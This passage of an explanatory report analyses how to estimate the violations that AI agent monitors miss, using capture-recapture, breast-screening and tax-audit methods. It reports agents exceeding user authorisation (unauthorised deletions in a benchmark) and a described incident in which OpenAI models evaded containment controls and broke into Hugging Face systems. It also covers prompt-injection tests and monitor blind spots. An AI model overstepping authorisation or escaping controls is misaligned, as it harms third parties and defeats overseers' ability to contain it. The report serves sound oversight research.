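The published fall in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, combines results from unseen and shared attacks. Anthropic had used the shared attacks to improve the classifier, so the miss rate on new attacks may be higher than 7%. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the changes Anthropic reports would have lowered it to about 8%.

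Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Apollo designed them to find the guard's weaknesses, which tends to raise the miss rate. But openly malicious actions may be easier to recognise than well-meant ones that go beyond what the user wanted. The 7% figure could therefore be too high or too low for real traffic.

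### Deliberately ambiguous tasks

The highest rates come from an independent benchmark, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches or stored files, cancel jobs, or restart services. The user's purpose was always clear, but the wording could leave doubt about which items they meant. The right items sat next to similar ones that the agent was not supposed to touch. Fixed rules determined which items the user had authorised.

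The researchers set up situations in which the agent was likely to exceed what the user had authorised, then judged what it did, rather than planting the dangerous actions themselves. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of which affected items the user had not authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of these 142, or 81%, with an interval from 74% to 87%. The rates are the same in the first version of the paper and in the April 2026 revision.

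The 81% includes actions that the classifier never saw. Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 51 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows by design. The classifier examined the other 91 and allowed 64, so its own miss rate was 70%. A user would have faced the 81% rate on these tasks, because both groups of actions went through. Even 70% is about four times the 17% that Anthropic found on its real actions.

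The choice of tasks raised the overall miss rate. Deleting stored files accounted for 84 of the 142 unauthorised actions, and auto mode allowed 78 of those. It allowed 37 of the 58 unauthorised actions, or 64%, on the other three kinds of task.

False alarms were also much more common than in ordinary use. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it examined (32%), compared with 0.4% of the ordinary actions in Anthropic's test. It was apparently bad at distinguishing authorised actions from similar unauthorised ones, and a stricter threshold would probably have blocked more of both.

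Errors in the labels are unlikely to explain the result. A language model judged each action against the fixed rules, and a person who independently checked 50 of the verdicts agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed verdicts lowers the overall miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. However, Ji and colleagues tested only one model on simulated systems and ran each request once.

They describe the benchmark as a stress test and say that its rates do not contradict Anthropic's. Both sets of rates could be right if the classifier misses ambiguous violations more often than clear ones. Suppose it misses 5.7% of clear violations, as with the data leaks, and 70% of ambiguous ones. It would then miss about 12% of all violations if a tenth of them were ambiguous, and about 38% if half were. None of these tests establishes what share of violations are ambiguous in real use.

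### Tests that measure more than the guard

Some tests plant an attack on the agent, and the monitor matters only if the attack works. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI agent in material that it reads. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

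This result is weak evidence that auto mode's miss rate was zero, because the guard had hardly any harmful actions to catch. The models themselves resisted almost every attack. With the guard switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, or about two in 2,160 if each model faced all 720. The same test was more informative about OpenAI's guard. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without the guard and 5.83% with it, which suggests that the guard stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version.

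A test can also show whether a guard detects the danger in a planted violation or blocks anything that looks similar. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless twin that used the same request and command but differed in the command's effects. Guards that judged the text alone tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither. With six existing systems, between 35% and 94% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The paper's own guard, which runs each command in an isolated environment and examines its effects before deciding, reduced that share to 7.8% and blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins.

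One of the six systems was auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its results do not measure the guard Anthropic provides. The share of tasks that end in harm is also not a miss rate, because an agent may refuse a dangerous task before the guard has anything to block.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Planted tests don't measure how much harm occurs in real use. Anthropic tried to estimate this from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

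These percentages are the precision of Anthropic's safety systems at finding such sessions in each mode. The share of all sessions that contained serious harm also depends on how many sessions the systems flagged and how many harmful ones they missed.

Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 sessions in each mode, they found 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 24 in auto mode. If they flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions instead, they found 72 harmful ones, and auto mode would look slightly worse than manual approval. The systems could flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, a blocked action made a session more likely to be flagged even though no harm had followed.

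The comparison would favour auto mode if the safety systems flagged the same share of sessions in both modes and were equally good at finding harm in each. Even then, the difference might not be due to the guard, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work. If the model graded those sessions correctly, the 2.4% shows that some serious harm got past auto mode in real use. To compare how often serious harm happens in the two modes, Anthropic would also need to grade a random sample of the unflagged sessions from each.

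## Estimating misses from a second source of detections

Planted violations may differ from real ones. A second detector, such as another monitor, a complaints line or a company's employees, can supply real violations to test the first one on. Biologists use the same idea to count animals, in a method statisticians call capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) traces the basic formula to Petersen's work in 1896.

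### The overlap calculation

Suppose the first detector finds *a* violations, the second finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same violations. The total, *N*, is unknown. The first detector's recall is *a*/*N*, and among the violations that the second detector found, it is *m*/*b*. If the first detector is no better or worse at finding those violations than the rest, the two fractions should be about equal:

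*m* / *b* = *a* / *N*, so estimated *N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

Together, the detectors found *a* + *b* − *m* different violations. Subtracting these from the estimated total gives the number that both missed:

*ab*/*m* − *a* − *b* + *m* = (*a* − *m*)(*b* − *m*) / *m*

The estimated number of cases that both detectors missed is the number that only the first found, multiplied by the number that only the second found, divided by the number that both found.

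In the running example, the monitor has caught 800 violations. Suppose a complaints line independently finds 100 violations. In world A, we would expect the monitor to have caught about 80 of those, which gives an estimated total of 800 × 100 / 80 = 1,000. In world B, we would expect it to have caught about 10, which gives 8,000. This works even if the complaints line has very low recall. In world B, it finds little more than 1% of violations. But the estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 10 matches out of 100, a 95% interval for the total runs from about 4,600 to 14,500.

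The calculation also requires correct labels and correct matching. If 20 harmless actions were wrongly counted as violations among the complaints in world A, *b* would be 120 and the estimated total 1,200. If the organisation failed to match 10 of the complaints to violations it had already caught, *m* would be 70 and the estimate about 1,140. Both errors raise the estimated total, so the monitor appears to miss a larger share of violations than it does.

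### When the detectors are not independent

The formula assumes that the two detectors are independent, meaning that a violation's chance of being found by one does not depend on whether the other found it. Statisticians measure departures from this with an odds ratio:

*ψ* = (found by both × found by neither) / (only first × only second)

It equals 1 when the detectors are independent. Rearranging it gives

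found by neither = *ψ* × (only first × only second) / found by both

so the true number missed by both is the formula's prediction multiplied by *ψ*. An organisation can't calculate *ψ* from the overlap, because *ψ* includes the number it is trying to estimate. As *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) points out, that number could be any whole number from zero upwards, so the data do not determine the total without a further assumption.

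*On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes two sources of dependence, one of which is contact between the detectors. For example, *Legionnaires’ disease* compares two lists of cases in Wallonia, Belgium. The microbiologists who produced the second list also had a legal duty to report cases to the first, official list, so the same patients probably appeared on both more often than they would have if the lists were independent. That would make the estimated number of cases too low and the official list look more complete than it was.

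The other source of dependence is that some cases are easier to detect than others, which can matter even if the detectors never communicate. Suppose there are 1,000 violations, half of them conspicuous and half subtle. Two detectors work independently, and each finds 80% of the conspicuous violations and 10% of the subtle ones.

| | Conspicuous | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 320 | 5 | 325 |
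| Only first | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Only second | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Found by neither | 20 | 405 | 425 |
| Formula's prediction for neither | 20 | 405 | 48 |

The formula is exact within each type, but when the types are combined it predicts 48 violations missed by both detectors instead of 425. Most violations that either detector finds are conspicuous, and the other detector usually finds them too, so the large overlap makes it seem that few were missed by both.

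Estimating misses separately for the two types solves the problem here, but an organisation can do this only if it knows what makes a violation hard to find and can sort the known violations on that basis. As with planted violations, a type that neither source detects would add nothing to the estimate.

Dependence can also be negative, which makes the estimate too high. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* describes two lists that each tend to cover a different region. If the two detectors above specialised in different halves of the 1,000 violations, each finding 80% of its own half and 10% of the other, they would have only 80 violations in common, and the formula would estimate a total of about 2,530.

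If an organisation is confident that any dependence between the two sources is positive, it can treat the estimated number of violations as a minimum and the resulting recall as a maximum.

### Testing the formula on planted commands

The true total is known in the tester study, in which paid testers and Claude Code's guard judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The table sorts these commands by who caught them. Anthropic published two of the numbers, 800 and 6, and the other two follow by subtraction from its totals. The calculations below are not Anthropic's.

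| | Testers rejected | Testers approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Guard allowed** | 6 | 110 |

If nobody knew how many dangerous commands there were, the formula would give 800 × 6 / 137, or about 35, as the number missed by both. The true number is 110, which is larger by a factor equal to the odds ratio, (137 × 110) / (800 × 6), or about 3.1.

The guard blocked 96% of the commands that testers rejected but only 88% of those they approved. An analyst who took 96% as the guard's recall would put its miss rate at 4%, when it was 11%. The analyst would estimate that the guard missed about 41 commands, including those that only the testers caught, when it missed 116.

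The analyst could not have noticed the problem from the three visible numbers, 137, 800 and 6, because they would be the same whether both had missed 35 commands, 110 or 1,000. The guard's recall would be 96%, 89% or 48%, respectively.

The prediction also depends heavily on the 6 commands that only testers caught. A 95% interval around that small count runs from about 2 to 13, so the prediction could be anywhere from about 12 to 76. Even the upper figure is below 110, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the error. The odds ratio is uncertain too, with an interval from about 1.4 to 7.3. If the vendor used only a few different commands, the uncertainty is even larger.

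An organisation should not use the factor of 3.1 to correct its own estimates. All the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers' lapses of attention may have had little to do with how hard a command was to recognise. Real violations probably vary more in how easy they are to notice, which could make the dependence much stronger.

### Software inspections

Software teams have estimated how many faults remain in a document or program from the overlap between the faults that different inspectors find. Mills had proposed planting faults for this purpose, and in 1973 Basin suggested using a second tester instead and treating the first tester's finds as the planted faults. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes this history and tests the method on documents with known faults.

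An earlier study judged its estimates by asking the inspectors whether they seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did. This is weak support, because inspectors cannot know about faults that everyone missed.

Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight people had separately inspected each of eight requirements documents, which contained 15 to 29 known faults. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more inspectors, estimated the number of faults from the overlap in what each team's members had found, and compared each estimate with the known number.

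The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard, which included a median error of no more than 20%. The best method for teams of three, the jackknife, allows some faults to be harder to find than others, but its median error was still −27%. With that error, the estimate for a document with 27 faults would be about 20.

Other methods that allow for differences between faults had smaller median errors but sometimes failed badly. One estimate from a team of three inspectors was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife with at least four inspectors, and note that underestimates may do more harm than overestimates because they lead a team to stop checking too soon.

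The known faults in the NASA documents were the ones people found in later stages of development. If some faults were never found, the "true" number was too low, and the estimates fell short by more than the published errors indicate.

### Adding a third source

A third source can reveal dependence between the first two. *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* (Héraud-Bousquet, Lot and colleagues, 2012) estimated how many children under 13 in mainland France received an HIV diagnosis between 2003 and 2006. Paediatricians' mandatory reports to the authorities covered 110 children, a long-running research cohort of mothers and children included 101, and a survey of laboratories found 129. Removing duplicates left 216 children.

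The mandatory reports and the cohort had 59 children in common, so the formula gives a total of 110 × 101 / 59, or 188. This is too low, because the three sources had already found 216. The other two pairs of sources gave totals of 261 and 330.

The laboratory survey shows where the first estimate went wrong. The published totals and estimates imply the following counts for the 129 children in the survey:

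| | In mandatory reports | Not in mandatory reports |
|---|---|---|
| **In the cohort** | 28 | 22 |
| **Not in the cohort** | 15 | 64 |

Within this group, the overlap formula predicts that 15 × 22 / 28, or about 12 children, would be missing from both the reports and the cohort, but 64 were. The odds ratio between the two sources is 5.4, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 12.1. Héraud-Bousquet and colleagues suggest that doctors who took part in the cohort were more aware of their duty to report.

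This odds ratio describes only children whom the laboratories found. To estimate how many children all three sources missed, the researchers had to assume something about the rest. One option is to assume that the dependence between the reports and the cohort was just as strong among children missing from the laboratory survey. Of those children, 31 were in both the reports and the cohort, 36 only in the reports and 20 only in the cohort. The estimate of those missing from all three is then

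5.4 × 36 × 20 / 31 ≈ 126

which gives a total of 342. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes the general version of this assumption, which statisticians call "no highest-order interaction", and notes that it becomes harder to interpret with more than three lists. It is weaker than assuming independence, but the same data can't test it.

The researchers compared several models. Treating all three sources as independent gave a total of 265 but fitted the data badly. A model that left out any dependence between the laboratories and the mandatory reports fitted well and gave 369. The final model also allowed for differences by birthplace, region and year of diagnosis, and gave 387, with an interval from 271 to 503. Fit measures only how well a model reproduces the children who appear in at least one source, so it can rule out some models but can't show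 which is right about the children who appear in none.

The mandatory reports covered 28% of the diagnosed children, based on the final estimate of 387. The first two-source estimate of 188 would have put their coverage at 59%. The final figure is also uncertain because the sources shared no identifier, so the researchers had to match children by details such as sex, year of birth and hospital. A missed match would usually make the estimate too high.

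Many studies never check for dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of research that used hospital records, found only one capture-recapture study with three databases. It recommends at least three, because checking for dependence among a set of sources requires one more source. An organisation with a monitor and a complaints line could use a random sample of unflagged cases as the third source, but a sample large enough to contain many violations would already be enough to estimate recall directly.

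### Cancers found between screenings

Breast screening programmes have a well-established system for learning about their misses from cancers diagnosed outside screening. Doctors call a breast cancer an interval cancer if it is diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the woman's next scheduled screening. These cancers are usually found because the woman notices symptoms.

Interval cancers cannot serve as the second catch in the overlap formula, because a woman whose cancer was found at screening is treated and doesn't later turn up with the same cancer undiagnosed. The overlap is therefore always zero, and the formula would divide by it. Complaints about a guard have the same limitation, since nobody is harmed by an action the guard blocked. Programmes instead count interval cancers as misses and calculate recall in the usual way. This gives a good estimate only if nearly all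 missed cancers surface before the next screening and someone connects them to the earlier result.

In England, where women are screened every three years, about 9 in every 1,000 women screened have a cancer detected at the appointment and about 3 have an interval cancer, according to the official guidance, *Breast screening*. If every interval cancer counted as a miss, recall would be 9 out of 12, or 75%. But about 80% of the interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, and some had probably not begun to grow yet. Another 13% showed changes too subtle for most readers to detect, and the remaining 7% showed changes that most readers would have detected.

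| What counts as a miss | Misses per 1,000 women | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every interval cancer | 3.0 | 75% |
| Any that showed on the earlier mammogram | 0.6 | 94% |
| Only those most readers would have detected | 0.2 | 98% |

The first figure measures how well the whole programme finds cancers before they cause symptoms, and the last measures how often readers make clear mistakes. A monitor's owner must likewise choose whether to count violations that left no trace in the logs as misses.

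The share of clear mistakes also depends on how reviewers classify cases. In *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes*, radiologists reviewed 1,012 interval cancers and judged 235 (23%) to be false negatives, compared with 7% in England. English reviewers call a case unsatisfactory only if they all agree that the woman should have been called back, so some of the difference may come from the rules rather than the quality of the readers. To limit the effect of hindsight, at least two English reviewers must independently examine the earlier mammogram before they see the images taken at diagnosis.

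Estimated recall also depends on the length of follow-up. The programme in that study found 5,307 cancers at screening and recorded 1,653 interval cancers, so recall was 76%. If it had counted only the 484 interval cancers diagnosed within a year, recall would have been 92%. Longer follow-up reveals more of the missed cancers, but also includes more cancers that started after the screening. Some slow-growing cancers may be missed and still cause no symptoms before the next screening. If the programme finds them at that screening, it counts them as successes.

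Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, found published interval cancer rates from 7.0 to 49.3 per 10,000 screenings. Most studies of programmes that screen every two years reported rates between 8.4 and 21.1. The range partly reflects different populations and screening intervals, but some programmes may also be better at finding their interval cancers. *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* reports a rate of 2.91 per 1,000 women in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 1997 and 2003, with regional rates from 2.28 to 3.79. A low regional rate could mean better screening, less cancer or less complete records.

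A randomised trial avoids many of these problems when comparing two ways of screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women in Sweden. Half had the usual reading by two radiologists. For the other half, AI software decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar, and the programme looked for interval cancers the same way in both.

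Recall was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI was not appreciably worse.

The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If AI had found these extra cancers but left the interval cancer rate at 1.76, recall would still have risen to about 78%. Most of the rise in recall therefore came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer cancers surfacing afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might have caused symptoms after the follow-up ended, and others might never have. A monitor's recall can also rise because it catches violations that would never have come to light, with little change in the number of complaints.

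### Employee reports at OpenAI

OpenAI has compared an AI monitor with reports from its employees. The monitor, based on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, reads the reasoning and actions of OpenAI's internal coding agents soon after each session ends and sends suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the results OpenAI announced that March. In five months, the monitor had examined tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many caused by OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real session had triggered an alert of the highest severity.

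OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others that people might have missed. The number found only by employees is therefore zero, so under the overlap formula the predicted number missed by both is also zero and the monitor's estimated recall is 100%.

How much this shows depends on the number of reports, which Tarre does not give. If employees had reported 10 interactions, the monitor could still have missed up to 26% of violations like those, with 95% confidence. With 100 reports, that upper limit would be 3%.

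If employees notice only conspicuous cases, even thousands of reports would not reveal the monitor's overall miss rate. Suppose the agents committed 1,000 violations, of which 100 were conspicuous. The reports would not show how many of the other 900 the monitor missed.

| | Conspicuous | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 100 | 300 | 400 |
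| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Found by neither | 0 | 600 | 600 |

The monitor flagged 400 violations and missed 600, so its recall was 40%. But it flagged all 20 violations that employees reported, so the formula gives a total of 400 × 20 / 20 = 400 and no misses. Complete agreement between the two sources is little evidence about cases that neither can recognise, as with reviewers who share a monitor's blind spots.

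The comparison is still useful as a minimum test. Missing several of the reported cases would have been clear evidence of a problem with the monitor, and passing suggests that it works well on violations obvious enough for a busy employee to notice. The comparison also shows that the monitor finds things that employees don't. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on open-ended real work without more targeted tests. The monitor had scored perfectly on one test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI said this task was easier in several respects than monitoring real use.

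Employees may also fail to report what they notice. OpenAI teams observed misaligned agent activity in late May 2026 but did not raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

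### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

Those signs preceded an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

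Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, and attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI was also investigating, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that it detected the models' unexpected behaviour. But according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible for this attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

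Two organisations therefore detected parts of the same incident. The overlap formula would give a total of 1 × 1 / 1 = 1 incident, but this is not evidence that no others occurred. Hugging Face could see the attack because the agents had entered its systems and it had its own security monitoring. If an agent had broken a rule without leaving OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside victim to report it, and some outside victims might not notice an attack.

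OpenAI later identified other third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents had used in the attack. Such findings help establish the extent of the damage, but they don't count as independent detections, because investigators made them by following up a known incident.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, focusing mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July. Such an investigation can explain how the agents behaved, but because it starts from a known failure, it cannot show how often similar failures go unnoticed.

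The attack also can't be used to calculate a miss rate for the monitor that OpenAI described in March. That monitor covered ordinary internal coding work, but the attack began during security tests. Even an incident in the monitored work would add only one known miss, and recall would still depend on how many other violations there were.

English breast screening can calculate a rate from cancers discovered outside screening because it has a list of everyone screened, a fixed follow-up period and a way to link later diagnoses to earlier results. AI companies could publish the number of agent sessions and the incidents discovered in each period, which would give the incident reports a denominator. But an undetected intrusion may not produce visible signs within three years, so the rate would still be a minimum.

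## Estimating misses from differences between inspectors

Some inspectors find more violations than others. If an agency gives two inspectors similar cases and one reports more violations, the other has probably missed some. The overlap formula needs two detectors to examine the same cases, but this comparison works even if only one inspector examines each case.

Suppose an agency randomly assigns 1,000 factories to each of two inspectors. The thorough inspector finds violations at 300 factories and the hasty one at 200. Random assignment should put about the same number of violating factories in each group, so the hasty inspector missed at least about 100 and has a recall of at most 200 / 300, or 67%. Chance could move that limit anywhere from 57% to 78%.

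The true recall could be much lower, because the thorough inspector may miss violations too.

| Thorough inspector's recall | Violating factories in each group | Hasty inspector's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 67% |
| 75% | 400 | 50% |
| 50% | 600 | 33% |
| 30% | 1,000 | 20% |

The hasty inspector's recall is two-thirds of the thorough inspector's, but the agency can't determine either recall from its records because they fit every row equally well. The comparison also assumes that the thorough inspector's extra findings are real. If 50 of that inspector's 300 findings were false alarms, the upper limit on the hasty inspector's recall would rise to 80%.

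The organisation in the running example could send a random tenth of its traffic, 100,000 actions, to a slower and more thorough monitor. Its ordinary monitor catches about 80 violations in every 100,000 actions. If the thorough monitor catches 100, the ordinary monitor's recall is at most about 80%, which is its true recall in world A. If 7,000 of the 8,000 violations in world B are of an unfamiliar type that neither monitor ever catches, a thorough monitor that caught all the others would again find about 100 in the sample. The upper limit on recall would still be about 80%, but the true recall would be 10%.

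### Detection controlled estimation

Agencies often have dozens of inspectors and do not assign cases at random. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) addresses this by modeling violation and detection separately.

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a case with characteristics *x* is a violation. Let *G*(*z*) be the probability that an inspector detects a violation if there is one, where *z* describes the inspector or the inspection. If inspectors never raise false alarms, and violation and detection are independent once *x* and *z* are known, then

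P(violation recorded) = *F*(*x*) · *G*(*z*)

P(no violation recorded) = 1 − *F*(*x*) · *G*(*z*)

Cases with clean records include both harmless cases and misses. If 40% of cases are violations (*F*) and inspectors detect 50% of violations (*G*), they record violations in 20% of cases. The other 80% have clean records. Of all cases, 60% are harmless and 20% are misses, so a quarter of the cases with clean records are violations.

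To estimate *F* and *G*, the analyst chooses a type of curve for each, with unknown coefficients. A computer searches for the coefficients that make the actual records most probable. But the records depend only on the product of *F* and *G*, just as in the running example the records determine only prevalence multiplied by recall. The analyst needs additional information to separate *F* from *G*.

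One option is to use a factor that affects whether violations are detected but not whether they occur. The inspector's identity may qualify, because people deciding whether to break a rule usually don't know who will inspect them. If it does qualify, and inspectors with similar cases find different numbers of violations, the difference comes from *G*. As with the two factory inspectors, this comparison gives the ratios between the inspectors' detection rates, but not the rates themselves.

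The other option is to assume a particular shape for the curves. Suppose an analyst sorts cases from least to most risky, and the share with a recorded violation rises from 5% to 20% to 40% and then levels off at 50%. Nearly all of the riskiest cases may be violations, with inspectors catching half of them, or only half may be violations, with inspectors catching them all. Analysts often use a probit curve for *F*, which rises towards 100% as risk increases. With that curve and a constant *G*, the first explanation will fit better, although the records are equally consistent with the second.

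Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, shows that the shape of the curves doesn't help if both are exponential, because doubling the average rate of violation and halving the average rate of detection leaves every prediction unchanged. He reports that this is the only pair of curves for which the absolute levels cannot be determined even in principle, but he takes it as a warning that absolute levels are harder to estimate than relative differences.

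### Feinstein's estimates of tax evasion

Feinstein had already studied safety inspections at US nuclear power plants. His 1991 paper used research audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) of 2,267 tax returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985. Examiners had found understated income on about two-thirds of the returns, when weighted to represent all filers.

An examiner may find only some of the hidden income on a return, so Feinstein let *G* be the fraction of evaded income that the examiner detected. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of the returns, enough for him to estimate a separate detection rate for each. These examiners found evasion on anywhere from 25% to over 90% of their returns. Differences between taxpayers explained some of that spread, but after he adjusted for those differences, the examiners' results still varied widely.

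On average, examiners detected about half of the evaded income. Feinstein estimated total evasion by multiplying the detected amount by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985. In the text, he gives 90% confidence intervals of about 1.6 to 2.4 for these multipliers, but one of the paper's tables labels the same margins as standard errors, which would widen the intervals to roughly 1.2 to 2.7.

Some of the detailed results cast doubt on the exact level. Overstated deductions should be easier to detect than unreported income because they leave a paper trail, but their estimated detection rate was slightly lower. Feinstein called these estimates "somewhat troubling". If examiners caught all overstated deductions, the 1985 multiplier would rise from 1.96 to 2.77, and the detected share of evasion would fall from 51% to 36%. The 1982 multiplier would barely change.

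The estimates for senior examiners were also unstable. Senior examiners appeared to detect less than other examiners in 1982 (37% against 50%) but more in 1985 (52% against 34%). Feinstein suggested that the senior examiners had improved. The model may also not have fully separated examiners' skill from the kinds of return they received.

Feinstein explains that the method can be seen as finding the best examiners in the data, assigning them the highest detection rates and measuring everyone else against them. The best examiners' rate ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the model. He proposed giving a set of reference cases to outstanding examiners, whose findings could be used to set the absolute level of the other examiners' detection rates.

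The IRS already had estimates from a different method. In a 1976 study, examiners audited returns in the usual way, and a second group then rechecked some of those returns using information records that the first group did not normally have. The IRS used the extra evasion the second group found, along with special studies of items such as tips, to calculate multipliers between 1.0 and 3.28 for different parts of a return.

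For 1987, Feinstein's method put total unpaid tax at $83.7 billion and the IRS method put it at $84.9 billion. Both totals include the same $17.9 billion for corporations and people who filed no return. Without that shared amount, the estimates are still very close, at about $66 billion and $67 billion. Feinstein argued that this agreement between two very different methods greatly increased confidence in the general level. That holds for evasion that a good examiner or an information record could reveal, but both methods could still miss income that left no record and that even the best examiners never found.

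### Random audits and the tax gap

The tax gap is the difference between the tax people and companies owe and what they pay on time. To estimate part of it, the IRS audits a sample of returns through its National Research Program. *Tax Gap*, by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes how the program selects these returns. Because selection is random, the sample includes returns that no one would otherwise have examined, but an examiner can still miss hidden income on them.

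For individual income tax, the IRS audits a random sample of returns, then uses detection controlled estimation to estimate the underreporting that examiners missed and adds it to what they found. If the audits found underreported tax equal to 5% of all tax owed, and examiners detected half of what was there, the corrected figure would be 10%.

The latest official figures are for tax year 2022. The IRS divides them into three parts.

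| | Amount | Share of the gross gap |
|---|---|---|
| Underreporting on returns filed on time | $539 billion | 77% |
| Tax reported but not paid on time | $94 billion | 14% |
| Tax owed by people who did not file on time | $63 billion | 9% |
| Gross tax gap | $696 billion | 100% |

Late payments and enforcement reduce the gap to $606 billion, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. For 2021, they reduced it from $708 billion to $617 billion. The three parts of the gap differ in uncertainty. Taxpayers reported the $94 billion themselves, but much of the $539 billion depends on estimates of what examiners failed to find.

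The IRS gives no standard errors, because it combines several methods and projects the results to later years. The 2022 figure is one of these projections, so it may not reflect a recent change in how honestly people file. The gross gap has grown by about $200 billion since 2014–2016, but CRFB attributes much of that to inflation and a larger economy.

*IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) reports that the IRS had planned to publish its tax gap estimate for 2023 in autumn 2025 but had not done so a year later. In November 2026, the economist Paul Krugman still cited the 2022 figure as the latest (EconoTimes, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*).

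Records of detected evasion cannot replace the missing estimate. Audit revenue fell by 35%, from $10 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $6.5 billion in 2025, according to KMUW's *The IRS slashed its staff* (2026). Over the same period, the IRS cut its enforcement and collection staff by 27%. The fall in revenue doesn't mean that evasion fell, because revenue would also have fallen by 35% if evasion had risen by 10% and the share that audits detected had fallen by 41%.

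The risk of detection can also affect evasion. Natasha Sarin, a former Treasury adviser, told NPR that people are less likely to speed when they know police are on the road. A change in staffing that taxpayers know about may alter *F* as well as *G*, so an analyst can't use it to separate the two. Differences between examiners are more suitable, as long as taxpayers don't know which examiner they will get.

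Estimates also depend on what counts as a violation. The tax gap includes honest mistakes, but fraud requires intent. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates annual losses from fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion, based partly on simulations of detected and undetected fraud within the tax gap. Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* reports that Frank Bisignano, the head of the IRS, called GAO's definition too broad and said it included cases that ordinary noncompliance could explain.

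### Arthur Andersen's former clients

Sometimes an outside event makes inspections more thorough for one group of cases. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. Andersen collapsed in 2002, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had no reason to defend the old accounts, and investors and regulators were also watching these companies more closely.

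Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this event to estimate how much corporate fraud normally stays hidden. The extra scrutiny could reveal frauds that companies had already committed, but could not change how many there were. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and the scrutiny exposed all of it, then

share normally detected = rate of detected fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients

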